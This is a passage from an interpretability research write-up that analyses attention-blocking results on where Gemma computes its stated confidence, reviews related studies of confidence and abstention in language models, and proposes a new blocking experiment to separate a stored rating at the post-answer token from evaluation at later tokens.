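|---|---|---|
| Through PANL | 20% | 20% |
| Any other route | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 70% |
| Both, if the separate effects simply added up | 30% | 50% |

The first row is the same experiment in both columns. The last row is the control's 10% baseline plus each single block's excess over that baseline. For the last answer token, that gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30%.

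The results fall between what we'd expect if PANL were the only route and what we'd expect if it played no part. If it were the only route, hiding it would change about as many ratings as closing both routes, and letting only PANL attend to the answer would change no more than the control. If it played no part, we'd expect the opposite. Hiding PANL changes only 20% of the ratings, so later tokens can get most of the information they use without it. Letting only PANL attend to the answer still changes 40%, so PANL can't supply everything under that block.

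In both columns, closing both routes also does more damage than we'd predict from closing each one separately. We'd expect this if the routes are partly redundant, so that each can compensate for the loss of the other. It could also come from the score, because two small losses together may change the top-ranked class when neither would alone. Redoing the calculation with logit differences would help distinguish these explanations.

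The blocks also differ in size. Hiding the whole answer affects several source tokens, hiding PANL affects one, and the control blocks a single link. The first column is the safer comparison because each of its blocks hides only one token. General disturbance probably doesn't account for the whole 50%, since a block that differs by one link, PANL→last answer token, changes only 20%.

These figures are evidence that the model has more than one usable route, but they don't show that it uses more than one when nothing is blocked. Hiding PANL increases the attention weights on all other tokens, including those on the answer, so the block may itself strengthen the alternative route. A second route also doesn't have to involve computation on request. Steering worked at the last answer token too, so a finished evaluation may be cached there as well, and later tokens could retrieve it without computing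 a new one.

These figures make it hard to call PANL dominant. Blocking the PANL route causes a drop 10 points larger than the control's, while blocking the other routes causes a drop of 10 points for the last answer token and 30 for the whole answer.

### A stored rating or the material for one

A third possibility, between the two hypotheses, is that the model stores information about the answer at PANL before the request and turns it into a rating only afterwards. Later studies make this more plausible, because they find more information at that position than a single confidence value.

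In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, models verified their answers and then tried to correct them. PANL activations were better than a model's stated confidence at predicting whether it would detect an error. They also predicted which errors it could correct, which none of the behavioural measures could. When the researchers corrupted the answer, signals from PANL restored error detection. If the same vector helps with several later tasks, it might contain a general verdict that the model reads out for each task, or richer information that the model processes differently for each one.

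Kumaran found something that looks more like a decision already made. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token after the answer separated later abstentions from commitments with a pairwise score of 94%, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe for correctness reached only 66%. At the end of the question, before the answer, the abstention probe scored 68%. The vectors also formed two clusters along the probe's direction, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the trials, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%.

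This is consistent with the model having already decided. But the later decision depends on the same question and answer, so a vector that describes them well could predict it even if the model decides only when asked. The two clusters are harder to explain that way if they also appear in trials the probe wasn't trained on. Kumaran also steered abstention with a direction taken from the post-answer token, but applied it at the last token of the abstention prompt. This shows that the direction can affect the decision there, but not that the model retrieved the information from the earlier token.

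Kumaran concludes from the same study that stated confidence mainly expresses readiness to commit to an answer. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness by an average of 16 points on the pairwise measure. Confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options showed no such gap. In the non-reasoning models, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with those probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median score of 64%) but no longer predicted correctness (49%).

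*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports part of this. In all four models it tested, stated confidence and probability-based confidence each helped to predict abstention after controlling for the other. Miao and Ungar (2026) independently found, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, that models encode stated confidence and calibration in orthogonal directions. So a probe that predicts Gemma's rating from PANL may be detecting a disposition to stand by the answer rather than an estimated probability of being right.

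This readiness to commit doesn't change much with circumstances. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that several frontier models adjusted neither their stated confidence nor their decisions to abstain. This could be because the models reach a verdict before they process the penalty, but it could equally be because they process the penalty badly.

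A model can also have a confidence signal while it chooses its answer, before any evaluation of the finished answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simple choices, such as which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the logits of the two options. If this difference reflects the strength of noisy evidence, then as the task gets easier it should grow on correct trials and shrink on errors, because errors on easy cases are usually narrow. This pattern appeared in all but one of the combinations of model and perceptual task, and also when models judged which of two cities had more people. The study doesn't test stated confidence, which its discussion suggests may involve a second evaluation. It also doesn't establish whether that evaluation takes place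 before or after the model is asked for its confidence.

Information about uncertainty also exists before the first word of an answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes at the end of a question to predict how often a model would answer it correctly. They then removed or restored parts of the network in eight models. The interventions mostly affected the model's accuracy and the probe's estimate together, so they concluded that the same parts of the network produce both. In one of the exceptions, they asked who owns Google Street View and restored only the word "Google" in a corrupted prompt, and the probe's estimate rose but the correct answer became less likely.

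PANL could therefore use uncertainty that arose while the model processed the question. But later tokens can use it too, so shared circuits don't favour either hypothesis. The probe's estimate also isn't a stated rating, and in Gemma, interventions at the colon before the answer didn't affect the rating.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) provides direct evidence that evaluating the text can be enough for reasoning models. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence. Having it reason at length before answering made the ratings much more useful. A separate model that saw only this reasoning reconstructed very similar ratings. It had no access to R1's activations, so it couldn't have retrieved a rating stored in them. R1 itself may still retrieve a stored rating, and the result doesn't apply to Gemma's short answers, which come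 without reasoning to read.

### A blocking experiment that separates the hypotheses

A better test would treat the tokens before the request differently from the tokens after it. It would use the short prompt, where the rating is a single digit, and control what the tokens after PANL can read in all 62 layers. PANL and the answer tokens would read normally, so that the model could finish any evaluation it makes before the request.

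The measure would be the slope of the line relating the expected ratings after a block to those before it. The slope is near 1 if the ratings still distinguish between questions and near 0 if they don't. The table gives the slope that each hypothesis predicts. "Later tokens" are the instruction tokens and CC.

| What later tokens can read | Rating stored at PANL | Instruction tokens evaluate | CC evaluates |
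|---|---|---|---|
| PANL, but not the question or answer | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Question and answer, but not PANL | near 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| CC can read all three, instruction tokens none | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| None of the three | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The third row assumes that CC can read PANL directly, as the short-prompt results suggest. CC must be able to read the instruction tokens in every condition, because they specify what to rate and on which scale. The last row checks whether the block works. Later tokens would get almost the same input on every trial, so a slope well above 0 would mean that information was leaking. As a control, we could put neutral text before the question and hide the same number of tokens in that text from the same readers. The first token of the prompt should stay readable throughout because it is probably an attention sink.

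A slope near 1 in the first row wouldn't show that PANL stores a rating. PANL might instead store the answer's content, which the model then evaluates at the instruction tokens. To check this, we can keep the block and ask the model to repeat the answer instead of rating it. If it can no longer repeat the answer but can still rate it as before, PANL probably holds an evaluation. If it can do both, we still can't tell which one PANL stores.

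The second row has a similar ambiguity, because the answer tokens may also contain a finished evaluation. We could test this by letting later tokens read the question and answer vectors only from early layers, where probes can't yet decode confidence. If the ratings stayed intact, the later tokens would have to be doing much of the evaluation themselves. If they didn't, the result would be less clear, since the early vectors may also lack facts that an evaluation needs.

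Judging by the long-prompt figures, the first two rows may well both give intermediate or high slopes. The model would then have two usable routes, and blocking couldn't show how much it relies on each in normal operation. To measure that, we would make the routes conflict. We would leave the question and answer readable, but replace PANL's vector in every layer with the one from a question that got a very different rating. If Gemma's own rating was 9, the other question's was 3 and the new rating is 7, the swap has moved the rating a third of the way. The published swaps replaced PANL's vector at one layer at a time, so later tokens could still read the original vector in earlier layers.
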